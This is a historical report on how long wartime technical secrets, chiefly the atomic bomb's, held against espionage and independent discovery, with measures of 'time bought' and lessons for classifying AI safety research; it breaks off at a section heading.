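# How long wartime technical secrets held against espionage and independent discovery

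## What it means for a technical secret to hold

Governments classify technical work to keep it from rivals, but rivals often get it anyway by spying, by inference or by making the same discovery. The atomic bomb is one of the best-studied cases. Other cases include radar, nerve agents, codebreaking and, since 2023, the work of AI developers. These cases are relevant to the newer question of how long a state could keep classified AI safety research from a determined rival.

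A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people cleared to know it. Arvin Quist writes in *Introduction to Classification* that the government first gives the information a special designation, such as "Secret", and then restricts access to it.

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on detecting when they do not. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the field into assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The work ranges from tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested to methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They also hold that such research is often an "area of mutual interest" for competing companies and countries,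 at least outside sensitive intellectual property. A state that classified it would be assuming otherwise, and how much it gained would depend on how many months or years it could expect to keep the research to itself.

This report uses a few terms from AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model gives good outputs. The finished weights are a file that somebody can copy. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download that file. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes a model better or cheaper to train. In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This does not require having the teacher's weights.

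### Three measures of how long a secret lasts

"How long did the secret last?" can mean at least three things.

- *Time to compromise* runs from the creation of a result until a rival holds the information.
- *Time to reproduction* runs from one side's working result until the rival has a working equivalent.
- *Time bought* is how much later the rival gets the result than it would have if the first side had published.

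How long a secret held can depend heavily on how it is measured. In an invented example, State A develops a turbine alloy that survives very high temperatures and classifies the recipe the day it makes its first good batch. Two years later, a spy gives the recipe to State B. B needs three more years to build furnaces and train people to run them, so it makes its first good batch five years after A. Had A published the recipe instead, B's engineers would have read it within three months and made the alloy after three years and three months, 21 months sooner.

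Time to compromise is therefore two years, time to reproduction is five, and time bought is one year and nine months. Anyone who looked only at the five-year gap would credit secrecy with three years that B spent on furnaces. Small changes to the story move the three numbers in different ways:

| Case | Time to compromise | Time to reproduction | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy delivers the recipe after two years | 2 years | 5 years | 1 year 9 months |
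| No spy; B finds the recipe itself after six years | 6 years | 9 years | 5 years 9 months |
| No spy; B finds the recipe itself after one year | 1 year | 4 years | 9 months |
| A spy delivers after two years, but B began its furnaces on the first day | 2 years | 3 years | None |

In the last case, the furnaces are ready after three years whether or not A publishes, and the recipe is already available by then. The secret therefore holds for two years without delaying anyone.

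In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British bomb programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. This is a time to compromise, and he expects a similar one for an AI group that raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. His table of dates gives a time to reproduction of four years, from the first American fission bomb in 1945 to the first Soviet one in 1949. Neither figure measures time bought, nor does the difference between them.

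The time gained by secrecy matters most in a decision to classify, but it is also the hardest measure to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under publication. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said the most charitable case for secrecy is that it may slow the spread of weapons and leave more time for diplomacy. He did not think the argument was crazy, only difficult to support with evidence.

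### How a lead ends

Quist wrote his handbook for the officials who decide what to classify, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts it online. In FAS's *Security Classification of Information* he measures a lead against a baseline, the time that information would normally take to travel if nobody classified it, and he names four events that can end the lead:

1. Independent discovery. The rival reaches the result by its own work.
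2. Inadvertent disclosure. Somebody with clearance lets the secret slip, for instance in a conversation that an outsider overhears or in a supposedly unclassified document.
3. Deliberate disclosure. A spy passes the secret to a foreign government, or an official leaks it to the press.
4. Authorised release. The government declassifies the information.

(Quist also gives an equation for the probability of disclosure, which rises with the number of people who know the secret.)

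Only the earliest of the four events counts. If *D*, *I*, *E* and *R* are the times from the creation of the result to independent discovery, inadvertent disclosure, deliberate disclosure and authorised release, and *P* is the time the rival would have needed to get the result had its owner published it, then

time bought = min(*D*, *I*, *E*, *R*) − *P*

and where a rival would make the discovery before it could have read the paper, the time bought is nil. The formula as it stands counts information. It carries over to the working product only if the rival is waiting for that information and for nothing else, which is why the last row of the table reads "None".

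The policy implications mostly concern *D*, the date at which the rival would have found the answer unaided. Better guards can delay a theft or a slip, but not usefully beyond *D*. As Quist notes, if classification and security work as planned, the lead lasts until independent discovery or authorised release. To judge the value of perfect security, a government must therefore estimate how close its rival already is, which is difficult because the rival classifies its own progress too. FAS's *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, another chapter of the handbook, advises officials to ask experts what the open literature and informal talk among scientists already contain, and to ask intelligence agencies for the rest.

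Some secrets have no *D*. In FAS's *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, Quist takes up a distinction that the physicist Louis Ridenour drew in 1945. The date of an invasion is a subjective secret. A government chose it and can change it if it leaks, and although it is short and easy to understand, no amount of research will reveal it. An objective secret is a fact of nature. It usually takes a long explanation that only specialists can follow, but it is fixed, and anyone who asks the right question with the right equipment can discover it. Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that a listener has no way to find out a number he has thought of and kept to himself, but can work out how much uranium a bomb needs without his help. AI safety research consists almost entirely of objective secrets in this sense, though the particular questions in an unreleased test are closer to subjective ones.

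Reverse engineering does not fit neatly into the list. Engineers can take a captured weapon apart and work out how its makers built it, and Quist counts this among the ways an adversary can readily obtain information. The rival does the work, but the owner supplied the material, so the owner partly controls when the secret is lost by choosing when to field the weapon or sell the product. Distillation, in which a rival trains an AI model on another model's outputs, is hard to classify for the same reason.

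The formula also leaves out the harm secrecy can do to the side that keeps it. Quist warns that when an adversary could deduce a result from known physics or a minor experiment, classifying it may do more harm by slowing the home side's own development than it gains by slightly delaying the adversary. Ridenour went further, arguing against classifying scientific information at all. He preferred what he called "security by achievement," which meant letting scientists talk freely and staying ahead by working faster. He also accepted some concealment of weapon designs, to achieve surprise in their first use and to hinder countermeasures.

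### The nuclear background

Much of the evidence on *D* and *E* comes from nuclear weapons, so some physics is needed. In fission, a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, and the nucleus splits and releases energy. It also releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction keeps going only if there is enough material for the neutrons to hit. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) defines the critical mass as the amount of material at which a neutron from one fission will, on average, cause another.

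The first bombs used either uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which often captures a neutron without splitting. These are isotopes, forms of one element with different numbers of neutrons, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate them because they behave alike chemically. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment, and it requires enormous plants. By Ord's figures, isotope separation took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

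The other route uses a nuclear reactor, which sustains a controlled chain reaction. Early reactors used natural uranium and a moderator, a substance such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons, making them more likely to cause fission. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it, which is dangerous but far easier than enrichment. The United States pursued both routes at once, and Ord estimates that the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb.

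The bombs also differed in design. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another to form a critical mass, as the Department of Energy's *Gun-Type Design* explains. This worked for uranium, but plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously, and a gun would have brought the pieces together too slowly to prevent a fizzle. The plutonium bomb therefore had to use implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. The Department of Energy's *Implosion Design* calls the technique straightforward in principle but very demanding in the precision of its explosives. According to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*, the Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon with uranium from Oak Ridge, and the Nagasaki bomb was an implosion weapon with plutonium from Hanford.

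The hydrogen bomb is a separate invention from the fission bomb, with its own secrets. It draws much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to set it off. The United States had a fission bomb in 1945 and a fusion device in 1952.

### Four kinds of secret

Wellerstein has asked whether a nuclear secret is a blueprint, a substance, an equation, a fact or a set of processes. To measure how long a technical secret lasts, it helps to separate four things a rival may lack: the knowledge that a technology is possible, the knowledge of which route to it works, its design, and the know-how to produce it.

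Ord counts the fact that a bomb was possible at all among the most important secrets of the war, although it amounts to a single bit of information. Governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, and they could not estimate its cost to within a factor of ten. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. Once a government knows that enough spending will produce a bomb, it can spend with confidence. The first public use of the weapon reveals this secret, and the Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately after Hiroshima.

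A rival that knows which methods work can avoid spending money on those that don't. The Manhattan Project did not know which method of uranium enrichment would succeed, so General Leslie Groves, who ran it, agreed to investigate four at the same time. Two of them each took about a quarter of the project's budget. A rival that learned which ones worked could have saved a good deal of money, but it would not have learned that the best method was the centrifuge, which the Americans gave up on during the war. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later made centrifuges work at roughly fifty times the efficiency of the other methods.

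A design, such as a device's drawings, dimensions and materials, is vulnerable to theft because someone can write it down and carry it away. But a stolen design may help its recipient less than most people expect. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed detailed documents on the implosion bomb to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that Soviet scientists used them to coordinate their own investigations, as a check on results and a goal to reach, rather than as a blueprint.

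Production know-how is the hardest of the four to steal. MacKenzie (1995) contrasts explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and so stored, copied and transferred impersonally, with tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing. Groves told Congress in 1945 that the biggest class of atomic secret was the skill of American workers and managers, and that he did not think any other nation would acquire it quickly. He had an interest in saying so, but the project's spending is partly consistent with his claim. All the scientific work of the Manhattan Project made up only 8 per cent of its cost, by Ord's estimate, and about two thirds went on building facilities. Ord cautions that these figures understate the difficulty of the science, because first-rate scientists were scarce at any price.

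The gap between time to compromise and time to reproduction comes mainly from the need for know-how and the plant that goes with it. Software can close that gap. Wellerstein argues that written information is rarely enough, but he makes an exception for the computer virus, because its code is already the final technology. Model weights are more like the virus than the bomb, since a thief with enough computing power can run the file as it is. AI safety research is more mixed. A stolen program that tests a model for dangerous abilities may work immediately, but perhaps only the people who built it can judge whether to trust its results.

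## 1939 to 1942: fission papers disappear from the journals

Physicists tried to keep fission research secret before any government asked them to. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost at once. For the next eighteen months, scientists in New York, Paris and Berkeley decided for themselves, result by result, what else to publish. They published some findings and withheld others of much the same kind, so the period allows a rough comparison between secrecy and publication.

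### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in England, thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons in 1933, when nobody knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret (Weart 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues suspected that he was after money. They also thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

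The discovery of fission made the idea much easier to think of. By Ord's count, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it in the previous six years. After news of fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard had guarded his idea for more than five years, but within days it was nearly worthless as a secret because a different result had been published.

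Physicists did not yet know whether each fission in uranium released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi, who had just fled Italy for Columbia University, expected too few. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret, he answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February 1939 that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan. On 18 March Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

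The Columbia group had found the same thing. It had sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to hold them. Szilard thought there was still a secret to protect, because nobody had published the number of neutrons released per fission. At the end of March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan would work.

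The French rejected the pact in early April. In later recollections collected by Weart, they gave several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. As far as the French could tell, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind this unprecedented pact. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

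The French cable cited a news story. Science Service, an American press agency, had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which fission fragments emit seconds after fission and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. But a second release, in March, wrongly presented the French result as a confirmation of the Washington one, and the French concluded that the important facts were already leaking. Szilard cabled an explanation, and Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish anyway. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes the French decision to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart quotes the cables, so his version is probably better.

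On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. A secret German meeting on fission followed on 29 April.

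The value of a pact depended on how many other laboratories were counting neutrons. Fermi and the French believed that every nuclear laboratory was working on the question, but Weart finds that only their two groups were doing this kind of experiment, which took ingenuity and a powerful neutron source. If he is right, the two laboratories could perhaps have kept the neutron count from Germany for some months. They could not have hidden the idea of a bomb, which Badash and colleagues (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, call "common knowledge" at the time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign in 2015, judged it a limited or ambiguous success at best. Grace thinks, however, that his efforts probably contributed to the later censorship.

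### Voluntary censorship in America

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while American and Soviet scientists continued. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared worldwide by October 1939. The secrets still worth keeping were therefore more specific: whether a reactor would run on natural uranium, what it would produce, and how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

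Szilard began with his own work in February 1940, when he sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation of how a reactor of uranium and carbon would behave and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. A *Memorandum* (1940) of 12 March puts the materials needed at about 10 tons of uranium and perhaps 50 tons of graphite. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also asked the government's uranium committee to organise secrecy, and an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

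In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn, by steps, into a new element capable of fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and identified element 93, later named neptunium. Neptunium decays into plutonium, so they had published the first step of Turner's chain. They had not connected their work with the fission problem. Scientists from as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

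The letter seems to have given away less than the protesters feared. According to Ord, countries that could have used it apparently overlooked it. The Germans worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, two months after the Americans, though the Berkeley letter had appeared a month earlier and may have helped them. The British had the idea by about the end of the year. The Soviet nuclear programme lost its priority when Germany invaded, and the secret held there for nearly three years. The Soviets learned it from spies in 1943 and only then went back to read McMillan and Abelson.

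By then the physicist Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was building a more regular system. Smyth dates his proposal to an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, the body through which American scientists advised the government. It led to a Reference Committee under Luther Eisenhart covering every field of possible military interest, with Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, and they agreed to the following procedure:

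1. An editor who doubted whether to print a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart.
2. Breit usually posted it to the other members of the subcommittee, among them Harold Urey, Eugene Wigner and George Pegram.
3. They decided whether publication was safe, and Breit told the editor.
4. If they withheld the paper, a limited number of people working on the subject could still read it.

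Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Careers depended on such credit, and Szilard had already suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication. The scheme had no legal force, but the fall of France had changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The National Academies record that within a year 237 journals were cooperating, across all fields related to defence.

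Neither Smyth nor Weart gives a total for the papers held back. The few named cases include the two letters in which Glenn Seaborg's group reported the discovery of plutonium. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that they were not published until after the war, and APS News (2024) describes how the editor of the *Physical Review* eventually allowed their publication. The total is unlikely to be large because, by Smyth's account, war work soon absorbed most American physicists and referrals to the committee fell almost to nothing. Many of the missing papers were never written because nobody had time to write them.

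### The graphite measurement

The strongest evidence that the silence helped concerns carbon. A moderator is useful only if it absorbs few of the neutrons it slows. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption and found it very small, which meant that graphite, a cheap and plentiful form of carbon, would probably work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper but gave way when Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side.

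Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and got it wrong. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, who wrote up the result in January 1941, concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. The German project gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord notes that British scientists made a similar error, perhaps also because of impure samples, but had American allies to correct them.

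The error's role in Germany's choice of heavy water is less clear. Heavy water had its own advantages, since a reactor using it needed only one or two tonnes of uranium, against about 50 for a graphite reactor, and Germany had captured the world's main heavy water plant when it invaded Norway. The French had also settled on heavy water. Some historians, including Mark Walker, argue that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the bad result to impurities, but that army officials still judged sufficiently pure graphite too expensive. Ord, by contrast, writes that the Germans never discovered the mistake.

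Soviet physicists had correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing. (The Soviets made no use of it themselves, because they assumed a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite, which would have needed enriched uranium.) A paper by Fermi, a Nobel laureate, would have been harder to miss, and it would have contradicted Bothe directly. Withholding it probably removed Germany's best chance of a correction. This could have delayed a German reactor by anything from nothing to several years, depending on whether officials would have paid for pure graphite once they knew.

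### Flerov notices the missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium sometimes fissions spontaneously, without a neutron to set it off. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to a birthday profile in Scientific Russia, he got hold of recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished and that prominent physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that Western governments had classified the work because they were building a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

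Popular histories often credit Flerov's letter with starting the Soviet programme. Sonicbomb, a website on nuclear weapons, does so, but also reports that a Soviet spy had obtained a copy of the Maud report, Britain's secret study of the bomb, in 1941. Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb* instead treats a report from Soviet intelligence in London as the turning point. That report described a British commission on the bomb, gave technical details of a plant for separating uranium isotopes, and suggested that a weapon might be ready in two years. The Wilson Center, which maintains an archive of Soviet documents, says that both Stalin's scientists and his intelligence reports prompted him to start a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943.

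The timing does not settle whether Flerov's letter or the spy reports led the Soviet Union to resume uranium research. The State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to restart the work on 28 September 1942, five months after Flerov wrote and about a year after the first spy reports. The intelligence may have sat unused until he wrote, but Soviet scientists had appealed to the leadership before. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar that research, most of it published abroad, pointed to a possible chain reaction in uranium, and he asked for military work on atomic energy to be organised (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). No bomb programme followed. Flerov had a new argument in the missing papers, but by 1942 the leadership also had new evidence from inside the British project.

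The spy reports probably mattered more than Flerov's letters, because they told Moscow what the British were trying to build and roughly how, while Flerov could say only that somebody was hiding something. Stalin may not have read his letter. The army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His letters may still have helped by giving officials a scientist's reason to believe their spies. According to Ord, the Soviets worked out in 1940 why the papers had disappeared. If that is right, the clue went unused for two years.

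Neither source of information persuaded the leadership to give the programme much support. The programme had about 20 scientists in 1943, and in September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, for more support.

### How much silence reveals

German chemists mistakenly drew a similar inference about nerve agents. Germany had discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and the Allies had no equivalent. Historians of chemical warfare usually say that the chemists noticed that papers on related compounds had disappeared from American journals, and took this as a sign that the Allies had nerve agents too. The Americans were keeping insecticide research secret, among other things. The mistake may have helped the Allies by giving Germany a reason to fear retaliation in kind.

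Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the same reasoning can be strong in one case and weak in another. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 per cent belief that a rival has a secret project, and then the rival's papers on the subject stop. Silence is 90 per cent likely if the project exists and 10 per cent likely if it does not. Out of 100 such situations, 20 involve a project and 18 of those produce silence. The other 80 involve no project, and 8 of them produce silence as well. The observer's belief should therefore rise to 18 out of 26:

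(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69 per cent

If silence is instead 60 per cent likely even without a project, 48 of the 80 situations with no project also produce silence. Only 18 of the 66 silent situations then involve a project, so the same silence raises the observer's belief in a project to only 27 per cent.

Flerov was closer to the first case. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and its best-known researchers had no obvious peaceful reason to abandon it all at once. The German chemists were closer to the second, because by 1942 American scientists in many fields had gone quiet. TIME reported that year that the American Chemical Society had left explosives, plastics and rubber technology out of a meeting, and that the American Physical Society had heard only 50 papers at a convention that usually had 150 or more. This decline in physics also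 weakens Flerov's inference a little.

The same arithmetic helps to compare the missing papers with the spy reports. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a spy report is ten times as likely to arrive if the project exists as if it does not, and that it is independent of the silence:

| Chance of silence without a project | Belief after silence alone | Belief after silence and a spy report |
|---|---|---|
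| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 60% | 27% | 79% |
| 90% | 20% | 71% |

In the last row the silence adds nothing, since it is equally likely either way, and the spy report does all the work.

A censor who wants to hide one project therefore does better to withhold papers in many fields. The Reference Committee did some of this, because it covered all research of military interest. Its existence was public, and TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. The announcement gave foreign readers an innocent explanation for almost any gap in the journals, but it could not explain why so many fission physicists in particular had stopped publishing. Censorship this broad also keeps useful results from scientists at home who have no connection with the secret.

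## 1941 to 1945: what Soviet spies took from the atomic bomb project, and when

Between 1941 and 1945, at least ten people with access to British or American bomb secrets passed information to the Soviet Union. Some worked for the Soviet state security service, later called the KGB, and others for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Historians can tell to within a few months when Moscow received the most important items.

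Much of the evidence comes from Venona, an American project that began to break the code of wartime Soviet intelligence cables in 1946. The government kept Venona secret until 1995 and never used it in court, so the prosecutions of the 1950s depended on confessions. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, filled notebooks with extracts from KGB files, and these have since identified several people whom the codebreakers knew only by cover names. The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, has published a decrypted cable of June 1943 about a source called "Quantum". OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the American Energy Department, described Quantum's identity as still a mystery. He was Boris Podolsky, a theoretical physicist who gave the Soviet embassy a memorandum on uranium separation. The KGB soon lost interest in him because he wanted a professorship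 in Russia and would not join the bomb project.

The GRU's files remain almost entirely closed. The historian John Earl Haynes, who worked on the notebooks with Vassiliev, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) that there may be spies nobody outside Russia knows about. Moscow therefore had each secret by the date given below, but may have had it earlier.

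### The Maud report reaches Moscow

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. The British government set up the Maud committee to examine the idea, and in July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. According to OSTI, word first reached Moscow in September. Soviet intelligence had the full text of one of the committee's two reports by October, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history from the Leningrad institute where many Soviet nuclear physicists trained.

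Historians have disagreed about who passed it. The usual candidate is John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who saw the committee's work. Donald Maclean, a diplomat, told Moscow about a possible bomb at about the same time. Both belonged to the "Cambridge Five", a group of British spies who had met as students. Cairncross denied passing on atomic information in 1993, but Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that KGB files released later in the decade named him as the source of the documents. He was probably the source, though Maclean may have sent a separate report. The date is about the same either way, unless Cairncross had already sent a warning in October 1940, as one historian cited by OSTI believes.

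Moscow also picked up gossip. In late 1941 a physicist at Columbia University told a friend, a communist doctor in New York, that Harold Urey and other senior American scientists were about to visit London to discuss an explosive of enormous power. The doctor told the KGB. Neither he nor the KGB's New York office understood the news, but Cairncross confirmed to Moscow that Urey was coming. In Quist's terms this was an inadvertent disclosure, and it happened most of a year before the Army took over the American project.

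The Maud report gave the Soviet leadership the first of the four kinds of secret, the knowledge that a bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet officials had assumed nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Within months Moscow told its New York office to make the uranium bomb a leading priority and sent it the names of American scientists to recruit. The office recruited none of them. The German invasion had nearly stopped Soviet nuclear research, and Дьяков and Гуревич date the real start of work on a bomb to the spring of 1943, about a year and a half after the report arrived.

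### What Kurchatov learned in March 1943

A February 1943 status report in the Wilson Center's archive shows that Soviet scientists had done little by then. They had a laboratory in Kazan under Igor Kurchatov, but one apparatus for separating uranium-235 existed only as a draft design, and they were going to miss a 1 March deadline for producing enough of the isotope to study.

Kurchatov then wrote two assessments of the spy material for Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy premier responsible for the work. Each was handwritten in a single copy. The first, dated 7 March, was 14 pages long, and the second, dated 22 March, was eight. Yuli Khariton, who later led Soviet bomb design, and Yuri Smirnov quote from both assessments in an article that Libmonster reproduces in part. Kurchatov compared the spy material with what his colleagues already knew, so the assessments are unusually direct evidence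 of what espionage added.

Soviet physicists already knew much of this. The British had confirmed the spontaneous fission that Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered. They had also concluded that a bomb must keep its uranium in two parts and bring them together at high speed. Kurchatov wrote that this was "not at all new to Soviet physicists", since Flerov had proposed something similar and calculated the speed. The number of neutrons per fission agreed with published French and American work and with measurements from Kurchatov's own laboratory.

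The British choice of enrichment method surprised Soviet physicists, who had planned to study only centrifuges and considered gaseous diffusion practically useless for heavy elements. Diffusion pushes a uranium gas through a membrane with tiny holes, and the lighter isotope passes through slightly faster. In his memorandum of 7 March, quoted at length in *Свердловск и становление атомного проекта СССР* (Гудин, 2025), Kurchatov called the material on isotope separation the most valuable part of the intelligence and reported that the British regarded diffusion as the only rational way to separate the isotopes.

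He added diffusion, the option the spies had supplied, to the programme but did not give up the centrifuge. Fritz Lange, a German émigré, had a machine weighing about a tonne built at an aircraft factory in Ufa, and a small group in Sverdlovsk experimented with it for nearly two years. By the spring of 1944 they still had no repeatable results. Isaak Kikoin, who ran the separation work, reported in September 1945 that he had rejected the method for industrial use after these experiments, mainly because he expected only about 0.01 grams a day from each metre of centrifuge. The British preference for diffusion correctly indicated which method would work soonest, but centrifuges later turned out to be much the better technology.

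The letter of 22 March concerns plutonium. In the reports Kurchatov had noticed "fragmentary remarks" that a reactor might use uranium-238 as well as uranium-235, and that its products might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. As late as November 1940 he had told a conference that a chain reaction would depend on much better methods of separating isotopes, unless another way was found. The few stolen hints were enough because a journal had already published the physics. He went back to the American papers of 1940 on elements beyond uranium and worked out the rest, including that a plutonium bomb would need no isotope separation. He called the prospects captivating.

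Kurchatov found some conclusions in the intelligence material doubtful or poorly supported, and Khariton recalled him wondering whether it had been invented to mislead Soviet science. Checking the material was slow because so few people could see it. According to the *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Kurchatov needed Pervukhin's authorisation to show documents to the deputies who ran each part of the project. By mid-1943 he was writing to Pervukhin about the value of 237 documents on making plutonium and enriched uranium.

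Some of the later material was also already familiar to its readers. In July 1944 Kikoin reviewed a batch on diffusion and remarked that his group had studied the same question and reached similar conclusions. But he also found an ingenious calculation he could use in designing the machines, and he was most interested in a paper that gave an idea of how a whole separation plant would fit together. His group had reached its conclusions from theory alone and had no plant to learn from.

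### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs had joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany and fled to England in 1933. He began working on the British bomb project in 1941 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence late that year, according to OSTI. Haynes dated Fuchs's recruitment to 1943, but the earlier date is more likely. Smithsonian magazine also reports that he approached the Soviet embassy before he became a British citizen in 1942. He reported to the GRU on the British research.

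In late 1943 the British sent Fuchs to New York, where he worked on gaseous diffusion, and the GRU handed him over to the KGB. He first met his courier, the chemist Harry Gold, in February 1944. That summer Gold missed some meetings, and then Fuchs stopped appearing because he had moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos and had no way to tell anybody. The KGB found him again only when he visited his sister in early 1945, so for about half a year it got nothing from its best-placed source in the laboratory.

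In February 1945 Fuchs described the plutonium bomb and the implosion method to Gold. On 2 June, in Santa Fe, he handed over a fuller description, with a sketch and dimensions. The Americans first tested the bomb on 16 July. Fuchs returned to England in 1946 and continued to spy there, passing on information including early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

Venona codebreakers exposed Klaus Fuchs in 1949, when they read a 1944 message that contained his scientific work for the project. The FBI could identify him because few senior scientists had moved from the Columbia work to Los Alamos. The British confronted Fuchs, and he confessed in January 1950. Haynes notes that Fuchs admitted more about his spying in America than in Britain, so the dates of what he passed before 1944 and after 1946 are less certain than those from Los Alamos.

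### Hall and Greenglass

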